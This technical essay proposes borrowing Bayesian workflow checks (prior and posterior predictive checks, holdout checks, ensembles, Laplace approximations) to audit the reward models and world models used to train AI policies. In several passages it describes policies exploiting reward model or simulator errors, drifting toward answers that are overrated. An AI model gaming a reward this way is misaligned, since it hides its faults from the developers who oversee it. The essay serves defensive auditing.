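# Bayesian workflow checks as a template for auditing AI reward models and world models

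## Reward models, world models and the practice of checking a fitted model

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's output. A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the present situation and an action. Developers use both to train or steer a policy, the system that chooses the actions or writes the answers. The reward model replaces the people who would otherwise judge every answer, and the world model the physical surroundings in which a robot would otherwise practise. Mistakes in either model can pass into the policy.

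A statistical model, like a reward model or a world model, is a substitute for a process that nobody can observe in full. People who fit Bayesian models have long made a habit of checking a model before they rely on it. They simulate data from it, work out what it implies under chosen conditions and look at how it behaves at the extremes. They call the whole cycle the Bayesian workflow, and much of it can serve as a template for auditing reward models and world models.

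### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person chose. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter in a textbook on training language models from human feedback, describes the usual way to build a reward model from these choices. The developer takes a language model, attaches a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, and adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.

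The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They supposed that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an item is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

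Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. A pair that the network ranks correctly by three points has a loss of about 0.05, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by three points has a loss of about 3.05, so confident errors dominate training.

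The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of them, because each training pair compares two answers to the same prompt. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, but the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt predicts which one people will choose, and we can test that prediction against further choices. This makes a reward model an ordinary statistical model, so statisticians' checks can be applied to it.

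Lambert also covers related designs, including process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, and language models that follow written instructions to judge answers. The pairwise design is the most common.

### Learning what happens next

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, to video generators and to systems that produce actions and observations together. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) draws the line more tightly: the model has to take in a state and an action and return the next state, and plausible video alone does not qualify. In symbols, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write

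p(s′, o′, r | s, a),

the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the present state s and the action a. The "state" may be a list of physical measurements or a compressed internal summary that the network has learned for itself.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes the Robotic World Model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model takes the robot's recent body measurements and joint commands and predicts the measurements a fiftieth of a second later. AIFS, a network run by the European weather centre ECMWF, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present and recent states (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). AIFS fits the definition of a world model only loosely, since forecasters do not act on the atmosphere, but Zidan and colleagues interpret comparable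 forecasting networks as "learned world models of the atmosphere".

Both networks predict further ahead by taking their own predictions as input. This process is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. A small error at one step becomes part of the input to the next, so errors can grow.

### What a policy does with them

Zhu defines a policy as a rule that turns the history and the task into probabilities over possible actions. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model and the action is the text it writes.

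The standard way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection.

A system can plan with a world model by trying out candidate sequences of actions in it, carrying out the first action of the best sequence, observing the result and planning again. A policy can also be trained inside the model, as ANYmal's is. Each update of that policy uses rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, in 4,096 imagined environments at once. This training needs a reward for every imagined step, and a learned reward predictor has to supply it if no formula does. World models and reward models are therefore often used together, and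 a policy can then score well by exploiting errors in either.

### Twenty rats: prior, posterior and predictive distribution

The vocabulary of Bayesian statistics is easiest to learn from a small example. *Statistical Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath, 2025) uses an old experiment in which researchers gave a toxin to 20 rats, five at each of four doses. The numbers of deaths, from the lowest dose to the highest, were 0, 1, 3 and 5. The model sets the probability of death at σ(a + bx), where x is the logarithm of the dose and σ is the same logistic function as in the reward model. The two unknown settings are the level a and the slope b.

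The prior is the set of probabilities assigned to possible pairs of values (a, b) before the data are used. In this example the prior was flat, which means it favoured no value over any other. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each pair by the probability of the observed deaths under that pair, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior, which gives the probability of each pair given the data. Here the posterior centred on roughly a = 1.2 and b = 10.5, with considerable spread because the data came from only 20 rats.

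The predictive distribution gives probabilities for data not yet observed. To sample from it, the statistician draws one pair (a, b) from the posterior, simulates a new group of rats with those settings, and repeats this many times. For example, a draw of a = 1.2 and b = 10.5 gives each rat at the second-lowest dose a 12% chance of dying. The simulated results vary both because the settings are uncertain and because rats with the same chance of dying do not all die. Drawing the settings from the prior instead shows what the model implied before it was fitted to data, but this model's prior is flat and has no limits, so it cannot be sampled.

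The curve fitted the real data well, but the authors also simulated new data sets from the fitted model, with known settings, and fitted the model to each of them. Most of the fits looked fine. But one simulated experiment produced deaths of 0, 0, 3 and 5, and its fit gave an average slope of more than 95,000. Neither data with that pattern nor the flat prior put an upper limit on the slope. So the authors changed the prior to rule out negative slopes, because a higher dose of a toxin should not reduce deaths, and to make slopes much above 10 improbable. Refitted to the original 20 rats, the model gave a = 0.6 and b = 6.4, a much gentler curve.

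### The Bayesian workflow

That episode contains most of the cycle described in *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020). *Bayesian workflow* separates Bayesian inference, which is only the computation of the posterior, from the surrounding work of building, fitting, checking, comparing and revising models.

Building a model includes simulating data from the prior to see whether the model generates absurd data. Fitting includes tests on simulated data whose true parameter values the analyst knows, because a program can fail without warning. In checking, the analyst asks whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. The analyst then compares the model with simpler and more complicated related models. The paper puts less emphasis on picking a winner than on learning why two models disagree. Revision starts the cycle again, and the paper treats the bad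 models along the way as an unavoidable part of the work.

"Bayesian Workflow" gives several reasons for using a workflow. Computation is hard and can go wrong. Analysts rarely know in advance which model they want, and even a model they trust needs explaining. Sometimes two reasonable models lead to different conclusions, and an honest analyst shows both.

In the 2020 paper, Gelman and colleagues describe a workflow as "less precisely specified than a method" and expect most analyses to use only some of the steps. Their book *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view, and its website calls it "not a checklist or cookbook". In the blog post *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book*, Gelman lists what the book adds to his earlier textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, including comparisons of many models fitted to the same data, heavier use of prior information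 with simulations to test it, and experiments on simulated data. This approach gives an auditor a good set of questions but no threshold for passing a model. Gelman and colleagues say that nearly all models are wrong, so they check a model to find its problems rather than to reject it.

Most reward models and world models are single trained networks with one fixed set of parameters and no posterior. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) presents two forms of predictive checking, one that draws parameters from a posterior and one that simulates from a single fitted set of parameters. The second form suits these networks because it doesn't require a posterior.

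### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a reward model on human choices held out from training and report how often it ranks the chosen answer first. They test a world model on held-out recordings and report its average error. These numbers are useful, but they measure performance on situations like those in the test set, and a policy also reaches situations unlike them.

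Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly right and gives the other one ten points too many. Its mean error is a hundredth of a point, and a test set of a few hundred answers may well contain no overrated answer. But once the policy happens to write one, training rewards it heavily and makes similar answers more likely. The policy drifts toward the answers the model scores highest, whether or not they deserve those scores. The reported score rises as this happens, so it cannot reveal the problem. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends logging and reading the policy's behaviour.

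World models carry the same risk. Zhu notes that training inside a learned model depends on its accuracy for trajectories outside the training data, which a policy can produce when it tries new behavior. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging learned simulators by whether they rank policies correctly, remain reliable over long rollouts and resist exploitation, rather than by visual realism alone.

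The ANYmal audit shows that a world model can predict more accurately and still be worse for training policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released world model and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained inside the original walked, but 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed. An auditor who looked only at short-range prediction error would have preferred all 13 to the original. The study covers one robot with one gait, and the policies ran in a physics simulation that Singh built, never on hardware. The counts also don't prove that the failing policies exploited errors in the world models they were trained in.

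An auditor can check more than a model's average performance in three ways. In a predictive check, the auditor simulates data from the model and compares them with real data on a chosen statistic. In a conditional check, the auditor changes one thing in the input, or holds it fixed, and sees whether the output responds as it should. In a tail check, the auditor examines the highest scores or the rarest events. Ordinary test sets contain few of these cases, but a strongly trained policy is likely to reach them.

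### A proposal, not yet a standard

The proposal to apply the whole Bayesian workflow to reward models and world models combines separate lines of work. It is not an established audit standard, and no published work appears to describe it in full.

The closest precedent is *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024), which extends predictive checks to large generative models. A model such as Llama-2 7B continues a data set many times, and these continuations replace draws from a posterior. The resulting statistic separated tasks the model could learn from examples in its prompt from tasks it could not. The paper does not apply the method to reward models or simulators.

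In related work, *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) turns workflow checks into tests for probabilistic programs, such as whether the number of zeros in the data falls within the range that the fitted model predicts. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) takes a fully Bayesian approach, but it infers a distribution over the rewards that a language model seems to follow from the model's behaviour, and does not test an already trained reward model. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) is closer in subject, though its method is less similar. It trains a separate network to flag cases in which a reward model overrates a future that a world model has imagined, using the outcomes of matched real executions as labels.

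Most of the experiments relevant to the proposal are of this last kind. Researchers ran them to build a better robot or a better benchmark, so reading the results as part of a Bayesian workflow requires further interpretation.

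## How a predictive check works

*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) argues that a model that fits well should generate data that resemble the real data. A predictive check quantifies that resemblance.

### The procedure

As in the rat experiment, the statistician draws parameter values from the posterior and uses them to simulate a replicated data set, which has the same size and form as the real one. The next step is to compute a test statistic, such as the total number of deaths, in the same way from the real and the replicated data. After many repetitions, each with a fresh draw from the posterior, the statistician finds the share of replicated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. This share estimates the posterior predictive p-value,

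p = P(T(y′) ≥ T(y) | y),

where y stands for the real data, y′ for a replicated data set and T for the statistic.

If 310 of 1,000 replicated data sets reach the real value, p is 0.31 and the real data look ordinary in this respect. A p-value near 0 counts against the model because it means the model hardly ever generates a statistic as high as the real one. So does a p-value near 1, which means the model hardly ever generates one as low. The p-value is not the probability that the model is true, and its precision depends on the number of replicated data sets. For example, 100 are too few to distinguish a p-value of 0.001 from zero. The check also assumes that the fitting program computed the posterior correctly, which a separate method, simulation-based calibration, can test.

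*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) traces the idea to George Box, who in 1980 compared real data with data that a model generates from its prior alone. In 1984 Donald Rubin used the posterior instead, as Irwin Guttman had proposed in 1967. Box's version is now called the prior predictive check. Extreme values in its simulated data help to reveal priors that are too strong, too weak or badly shaped, according to *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the user's guide to Stan, a widely used statistics program.

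*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method to quantities that depend on the parameters as well as the data. One example is the total squared distance between the observations and their predicted values under the current parameter draw.

### A machine with too many good days

Suppose a factory records 200 faults in one machine over 100 days, an average of 2 a day. A statistician fits a Poisson model, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. Its only parameter is the rate λ, and the probability of k faults in a day is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

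The average number of faults per day is the obvious statistic to check, but the model can hardly fail on it, because fitting the model consists of matching λ to that average. With a weak prior, the posterior for λ centres on 2, so the replicated data sets also average about 2, give or take 0.2. The real average lies in the middle of the replicated averages, and p is close to 0.5. A machine that had no faults for 99 days and 200 on the last day would also pass this check.

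The number of fault-free days is a better test. At a rate of 2 faults a day, the probability of a fault-free day is e^(−2), or 0.135. The expected number under the model is about 13.5 in 100 days, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.135 × 0.865), or about 3.4. The factory recorded 30, almost five standard deviations more. Uncertainty about the rate widens the spread to about 3.9 days, but the model still fails the check because fewer than one replicated data set in a thousand contains 30 fault-free days.

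One possible explanation for this failure is that the machine stood idle on some days. The other 70 days would then have averaged nearly 2.9 faults each, and the assumption of a constant rate would be wrong. The check does not prove this explanation, but it gives the statistician a reason to investigate it.

The choice of statistic determines what a check can find. Gabry and colleagues advise choosing statistics unrelated to the parameters that the model fits. They did this with three models of fine-particle air pollution, fitted to readings from 2,980 ground monitors. All three models used normal distributions, which have a parameter for the mean, so comparing means would have been a weak test. They compared the skewness (the lopsidedness) of the real readings with that of 4,000 replicated data sets. The model with a single straight line for the whole world failed completely, the model with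 a separate line for each World Health Organization region did acceptably, and the model that grouped countries by their measured pollution did best.

### Looking at the data as well

A plot can reveal a misfit that nobody thought to measure with a statistic. The usual plot draws a smooth curve for the real data over many fainter curves for replicated data sets. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that the smoothing can mislead. Their example is a count of cockroaches caught in traps in city apartments, where many traps caught none. The default curve put too much weight on small counts and filled the gaps between whole numbers, where no count can fall.

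For counts like these they recommend a rootogram, which shows how often each number occurs in the real data next to the range the model predicts. Its vertical axis has a square-root scale, so rare counts remain visible. On a rootogram of the machine's faults, the 30 fault-free days would appear at zero, far above the predicted range, even if the statistician had never thought to count them.

### Using the data twice

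The average passed the check in the Poisson example because the same 200 faults were used to fit the rate and then to test it. Statisticians call this the double use of data. It affects posterior predictive checks in general, though how much it weakens a check depends on how closely the statistic follows the fitted parameters.

Moran and colleagues work through an extreme case. They fit a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ to n observations, and use the mean as the test statistic. For a large sample, the p-value is roughly

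p ≈ 1 − Φ((real mean − fitted mean) / (σ√(2/n))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The fitted mean follows the real one so closely that the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The denominator shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The fraction therefore goes to zero and p goes to 0.5, whatever the data look like. It does so even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of a sample never settles down as the sample grows.

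Double use also pushes p-values towards 0.5, so they are no longer calibrated. A p-value is calibrated if, for a correct model, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that rejecting models with p below 0.05 rejects a correct model 5% of the time. With double use, a value of 0.1 may be much more surprising than it looks. Rescaling the p-values can restore calibration, but in the Cauchy example the rescaled check still doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one, because the original p-value contained no information about the difference.

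The remedy of Moran and colleagues is to divide the data before fitting. The holdout predictive check draws the posterior from one part, y, and computes the real statistic on the other part, z:

p = P(T(y′) ≥ T(z) | y, z).

Because the test uses a new sample, the fitted mean no longer depends on the mean used to test it. When the data are normal, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the data are Cauchy, the mean of the new sample usually lands far from the fitted one, and the probability of rejecting the normal model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Moran and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the check is calibrated in large samples for statistics that are approximately normally distributed.

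### How an overfitted model passes

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Its replicated data then contain the same patterns, so they closely match the training data in an ordinary posterior predictive check. To show this, Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to only 50 observations. The model did reasonably well when the prior kept the coefficients small. When they loosened the prior, it overfitted and estimated the coefficients poorly. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 throughout, while the holdout p-value fell towards zero.

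The same thing happened with 100,000 articles from *The New York Times*. The model treated each article as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical words. The holdout check used half of each test article to estimate its mixture and the other half to test it. The ordinary check never rejected the model, even with 1,000 topics, while the holdout check began to reject it beyond 200. In another experiment, the model was linear but the data had curved relationships. The ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%.

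The holdout check can miss a model that is too simple. It also did not reject the model with very few topics, because such a model can compensate by making its predictions more spread out, and then hardly any real article looks unusual. An auditor should therefore look at the width of the replicated distribution as well as the p-value.

Splitting the data also loses information, and the result depends on which observations go into each part. With small data sets, Säilynoja and colleagues prefer leave-one-out checks, which compare each observation with a prediction based on all the others. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, avoid splitting the data. They use the fact that if a model is correct, parameters drawn from the posteriors of many simulated data sets should together look like draws from the prior. They rewrite every random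 quantity in the model as a number between 0 and 1 and test whether a posterior draw of these numbers looks evenly spread and independent. This provides some default tests but requires an explicit prior and likelihood, which most trained networks lack. Developers of large networks usually have plenty of data, so a holdout set is simpler, as long as nobody has used it to revise the model.

### Checks on generative networks

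An ensemble of networks can stand in for the posterior. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, picks one member at random for each replicated data set and uses that member for every case in it. The statistic can then be any ordinary measure of performance, including accuracy.

The choice of statistic matters just as much for networks as for the Poisson model. In *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) trained a language model on artificial text with a known structure. They first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a prediction leaves open. The language model scored 2.28, close to the 1.99 of the process that generated the text. But the text also had hidden sections that followed one another with fixed probabilities. On a similar measure for the order of sections, text from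 the original process scored 44.3 and the language model's text scored 64.8. The language model had learned which word comes next much better than which section comes next.

Deng and colleagues found related problems in articles generated by GPT-2, an early language model. Its largest version had a better perplexity on Wikipedia articles than its smallest (11.6 against 15.4), but the sections of the articles it generated were in no better order. The models are old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current ones. The method still applies, because a measure close to the training objective may improve while the structure of the output does not.

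*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, September 2026) adapts the holdout check to networks that generate data from a compressed code. In a variational autoencoder, for example, an encoder turns each image into a code, which is a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The textbook way to make a new image is to draw a code from a simple prior, usually a normal distribution, and decode it. The results often look wrong because the codes of real images do not follow that prior. Many developers therefore draw from the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to real data, called the aggregated posterior.

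The developer splits the data into three parts, trains the network on the first, and encodes the second to get a collection of codes. The developer then decodes random draws from this collection to produce the replicated data, and computes the real statistic from the third part.

Dutta and Moran first tried the check on a simple linear model with ten measurements and two hidden factors, using 500 simulated data sets. When the hidden factors followed the model's normal prior, draws from the prior and from the aggregated posterior both gave evenly spread p-values. When the factors formed two clusters instead, data generated from the prior almost always failed the check, while data from the aggregated posterior still gave evenly spread p-values. The wrong prior did no harm here because the measurements contained enough information to recover the factors.

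Variational autoencoders gave mixed results:

| Data | Statistic | p-values when resampling the encoded data |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with very heavy tails | Average size of the observations, on a log scale | Not evenly spread, with peaks at 0 and 1 |
| Daily returns of the S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices | Share of days on which both moved sharply in the same direction | Consistent with an even spread |
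| Images of handwritten digits | How clearly each image resembles the average image of one digit | Consistent with an even spread |

On the heavy-tailed data, networks with more elaborate priors did about equally well. The peaks may come from imperfect training, an imperfect encoder or too little data for the codes. Dutta and Moran also show that the p-values are calibrated only if the holdout set is small compared with the other two parts, because a large enough holdout set will expose even a trivial error in the codes. Developers have to check these conditions for each type of model.

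The theory also implies that a network that can only copy would pass the check. If the decoder exactly reverses the encoder, the replicated data are copies of the second part of the data, and the check is calibrated. A developer who wants to know whether the network generates anything new therefore needs another test.

### Language models without a visible posterior

A language model has no explicit parameters for the task in its prompt, so it is not obvious what to draw from a posterior. The generative predictive p-value in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* uses generated examples instead. The prompt starts with n real examples of a task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model generates more examples one at a time, and each is added to the prompt before the next is generated. A long enough series determines one version of the task, much as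 a large sample determines a parameter. The model then generates a replicated data set of n examples from the extended prompt. The test statistic is the average surprise per token (the negative log of the token's probability), computed on the replicated examples and on held-out real ones.

If the series were infinite and the order of examples made no difference, this p-value would equal the ordinary posterior predictive one, again under some technical conditions. The experiments with Llama-2 7B used a series of just ten generated examples and repeated the procedure 20 times. They tested whether a low p-value could identify tasks on which the model did little better than guessing, such as deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing. It did so better than chance at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. A version that omits the additional examples, and so takes less compute, raised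 fewer false alarms but missed more of the tasks that the model could not do. How much error the short series introduces is still unknown.

### Letting a language model propose the statistics

There are infinitely many possible statistics, and Covington and Miller consider choosing among them a major obstacle to predictive checks. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to make the choice. The language model receives a description of the data set and the program that defines the statistical model, and writes test statistics as short Python functions. Ordinary code then runs each function on real and replicated data and computes the p-value. A person can read the function and rerun it, so nobody has to trust the language model's assessment of how well the statistical model fits.

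When many statistics are tested, some will give low p-values by chance. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics tested. With 24 statistics and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected p-value must be below about 0.002. Estimating a p-value that small reliably takes well over 500 replicated data sets.

Li and colleagues tested CriticAL on artificial data for which they knew whether the model was right. The rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, CriticAL found more real faults than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and the variance. For instance, when the data had heavier tails than the model allowed, CriticAL proposed kurtosis, which measures tail weight.

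Another test used artificial data on radon in houses. The initial model ignored the floor on which each measurement was taken, and the data included two irrelevant variables as decoys. CriticAL produced 20 criticisms, five of which passed the significance test. Four of those five correctly identified the missing floor variable. A language model that only inspected the data and predictions gave generic advice, and revisions based on that advice often added the decoys too.

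They then applied CriticAL to 36 pairs of real data sets and models written by experts. Two language models judged its criticisms more transparent than the simpler critic's about 97% of the time, and more useful for revising the model about 76% of the time. Three doctoral students who judged ten of the pairs mostly agreed with the language models. In a more telling test, another language model used the criticisms to revise the original models, and its revised versions predicted left-out data better by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases.

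GPT-4 Turbo was not given the data themselves, and as a result it sometimes gave poor advice on transforming them. The clearest case was a model of mesquite bushes that could predict negative values although the data contained none. The experiments also used ordinary posterior predictive p-values, so an overfitted model could still pass, but an auditor could use holdout p-values instead. Applying the approach to a reward model or a world model is harder. Such a network can supply samples, but it comes without a short program that states its assumptions, and CriticAL relied on such a program to decide what to test.

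## What takes the place of the prior and the posterior in a trained network

Many checks in the Bayesian workflow need a prior and a posterior. Most reward models and world models have neither, so an auditor has to find substitutes. For a reward model, the pretrained language model it starts from acts somewhat like a prior. An ensemble of networks, or a calculation on the last layer of a single network, can take the place of the posterior.

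### Simulating from the prior

A prior predictive check can show whether data simulated from the prior could plausibly occur. It requires some knowledge of the subject but no real data.

Suppose a simple reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its correctness, clarity and length, all measured on the same scale. A statistician with no firm view of the weights gives each a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If two answers differ by one unit on all three features, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 10√3, or about 17, under this prior. The Bradley–Terry formula turns most gaps of that size into near certainty about which answer a person will choose. In roughly 87% of draws from the prior, at least 95% of people would choose the same answer. So a prior chosen to reflect uncertainty about the weights implies that people almost always agree, when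 in fact they disagree far more often. With a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the figure drops from 87% to 9%.

A neural reward model starts from a pretrained language model with a randomly initialized output layer, not from a short list of weights with a stated prior for each.

### The pretrained model as a kind of prior

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of that starting point survives. They took ten leading reward models from the public benchmark RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 variants of the question of what, in one word, is the greatest or worst thing ever, and ranked possible answers by the score the model gave them. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency (the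 pursuit of one's own goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends").

On the question about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the question about the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving some words high scores regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations.

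The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assigned to these words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The split therefore existed before anyone trained a reward model.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs on different amounts of data, more pairs helped, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap. But a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A pair of reward models from other developers showed a striking gap even after more than 630,000. These models were trained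 with a term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the bias.

These results cover only one-word answers and two kinds of value, and the team's own reward models had just two or three billion parameters. Still, the controlled runs are good evidence that the starting model matters, because nothing else differed between them.

Treating the pretrained model as a prior is an analogy that the study does not make. It fits in that the model favours some answers before it sees any preference data, and training on that data then changes its scores. But a prior is a distribution over possible parameter settings, and a pretrained model is a single setting, so an auditor can't draw a second reward model from it to see what else the developer might have considered plausible. Bayes' rule also fixes how much weight the data should get relative to the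 prior, whereas in a network this depends on the learning rate, the length of training and other choices that nobody made for that purpose.

The analogy is tighter for a policy than for a reward model. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from the language model it started from. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r the reward. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential term in the role of the data. Christian and colleagues ran the formula backwards and asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Up to a constant, it is the difference between the two models' log probabilities. They weighted this difference by how likely the models were to produce each word, because otherwise words that neither would ever use dominated the result. To test the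 measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, this implicit reward was always higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

An auditor can therefore do something close to a prior predictive check before any preference training, by comparing the candidate starting models on questions where a bias would matter. The auditor can then repeat the comparison on the finished reward models. If a difference remains, the preference data were too few or too uninformative on that point to remove it.

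### An ensemble in place of the posterior

A posterior shows which other parameter settings would have explained the data nearly as well as the trained ones. The most common substitute is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models from different random starting values, sometimes on different samples of the data, and scores each answer with all of them. The developer then uses the average as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Ensembles work for world models too. There, the uncertainty is the spread of the predicted next states, which an auditor can compare with the prediction errors on recorded trajectories.

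Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so two ensemble members can agree completely about people's choices even if one scores every answer five points higher than the other. This offset makes the standard deviation misleadingly large. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It finds the parameter values at the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the posterior falls away on each side, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution of the same curvature. A sharp peak gives a small spread. The full calculation needs a number for every pair of parameters, which is hopeless for a network with billions of them, so developers usually apply it to the last layer alone. That layer multiplies a list of numbers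 z, the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer, by a list of weights θ. The uncertainty of the score is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where the matrix H records the curvature. H is large in directions in which the training pairs often differed and small where they rarely did. An answer that is unusual in a way that the training data never tested therefore gets a large u. The method treats the rest of the network as if it were known exactly, so if z leaves out something important about an answer, u can't reflect it. It also describes only the area around one peak.

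### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compared four methods:

| Method | What varies | Language model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small output networks | Frozen |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to all layers | Adjusted separately for each member |
| Dropout | 20 random masks, each of which switches off part of the final internal state | Fine-tuned once |
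| Bayesian linear head | The last layer, through the Laplace approximation | Frozen |

The researchers trained reward models on three preference data sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Each method put an interval around each answer's score, and a prediction counted as confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap. The main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

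The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three data sets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. On a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence, since confident errors did not fall as fast as confident correct answers rose.

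The stated probabilities looked well calibrated, usually within ten percentage points of the observed frequencies on average. The observed frequencies also rarely fell outside the stated bounds, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the measure doesn't penalise wide bounds. A method that gave every pair the range from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

The intervals also don't correspond to a set probability such as 90%. They extended two standard deviations on either side of the score for the heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. To save computation, the Bayesian head also left out weights that belong in H. Those weights are never larger than a quarter, so leaving them out makes each training pair count at least four times as much as it should. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the uncertainty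 would stay useful while training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

### How much a small ensemble can reveal

Developers want these uncertainties largely so that they can distrust high scores on which the members disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from an ensemble:

r_cautious = −β log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β)),

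where rᵢ is the score from member i. A large β gives the ordinary average, and as β shrinks towards zero the formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight ensemble members score an answer at 3 and two score it at −1, for a mean of 2.2. With β = 0.25, the full formula gives about −0.6, while the normal version gives about −3.5, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues warn of this failure but still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members are too few to estimate the distribution's exact shape well. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

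More members would reduce that error, but not the errors that all members share. If every member starts from Gemma, they may all inherit the same leaning towards communion words, and their agreement would not be evidence that people share that leaning. The experiments of Christian and colleagues are a reason to add members built on a different language model, because Llama and Gemma disagreed on exactly the questions where an ensemble of Gemma models might look unanimous.

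### Testing the computation with simulated data

The program that computes whatever stands in for the posterior may be wrong. One way to test it is to fit data simulated from a known parameter value, as in the rat example. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* why a single trial of this kind proves little. A correct program's interval will sometimes miss the true value because the simulated data happened to be unusual, and a faulty program whose intervals are far too wide will nearly always include it.

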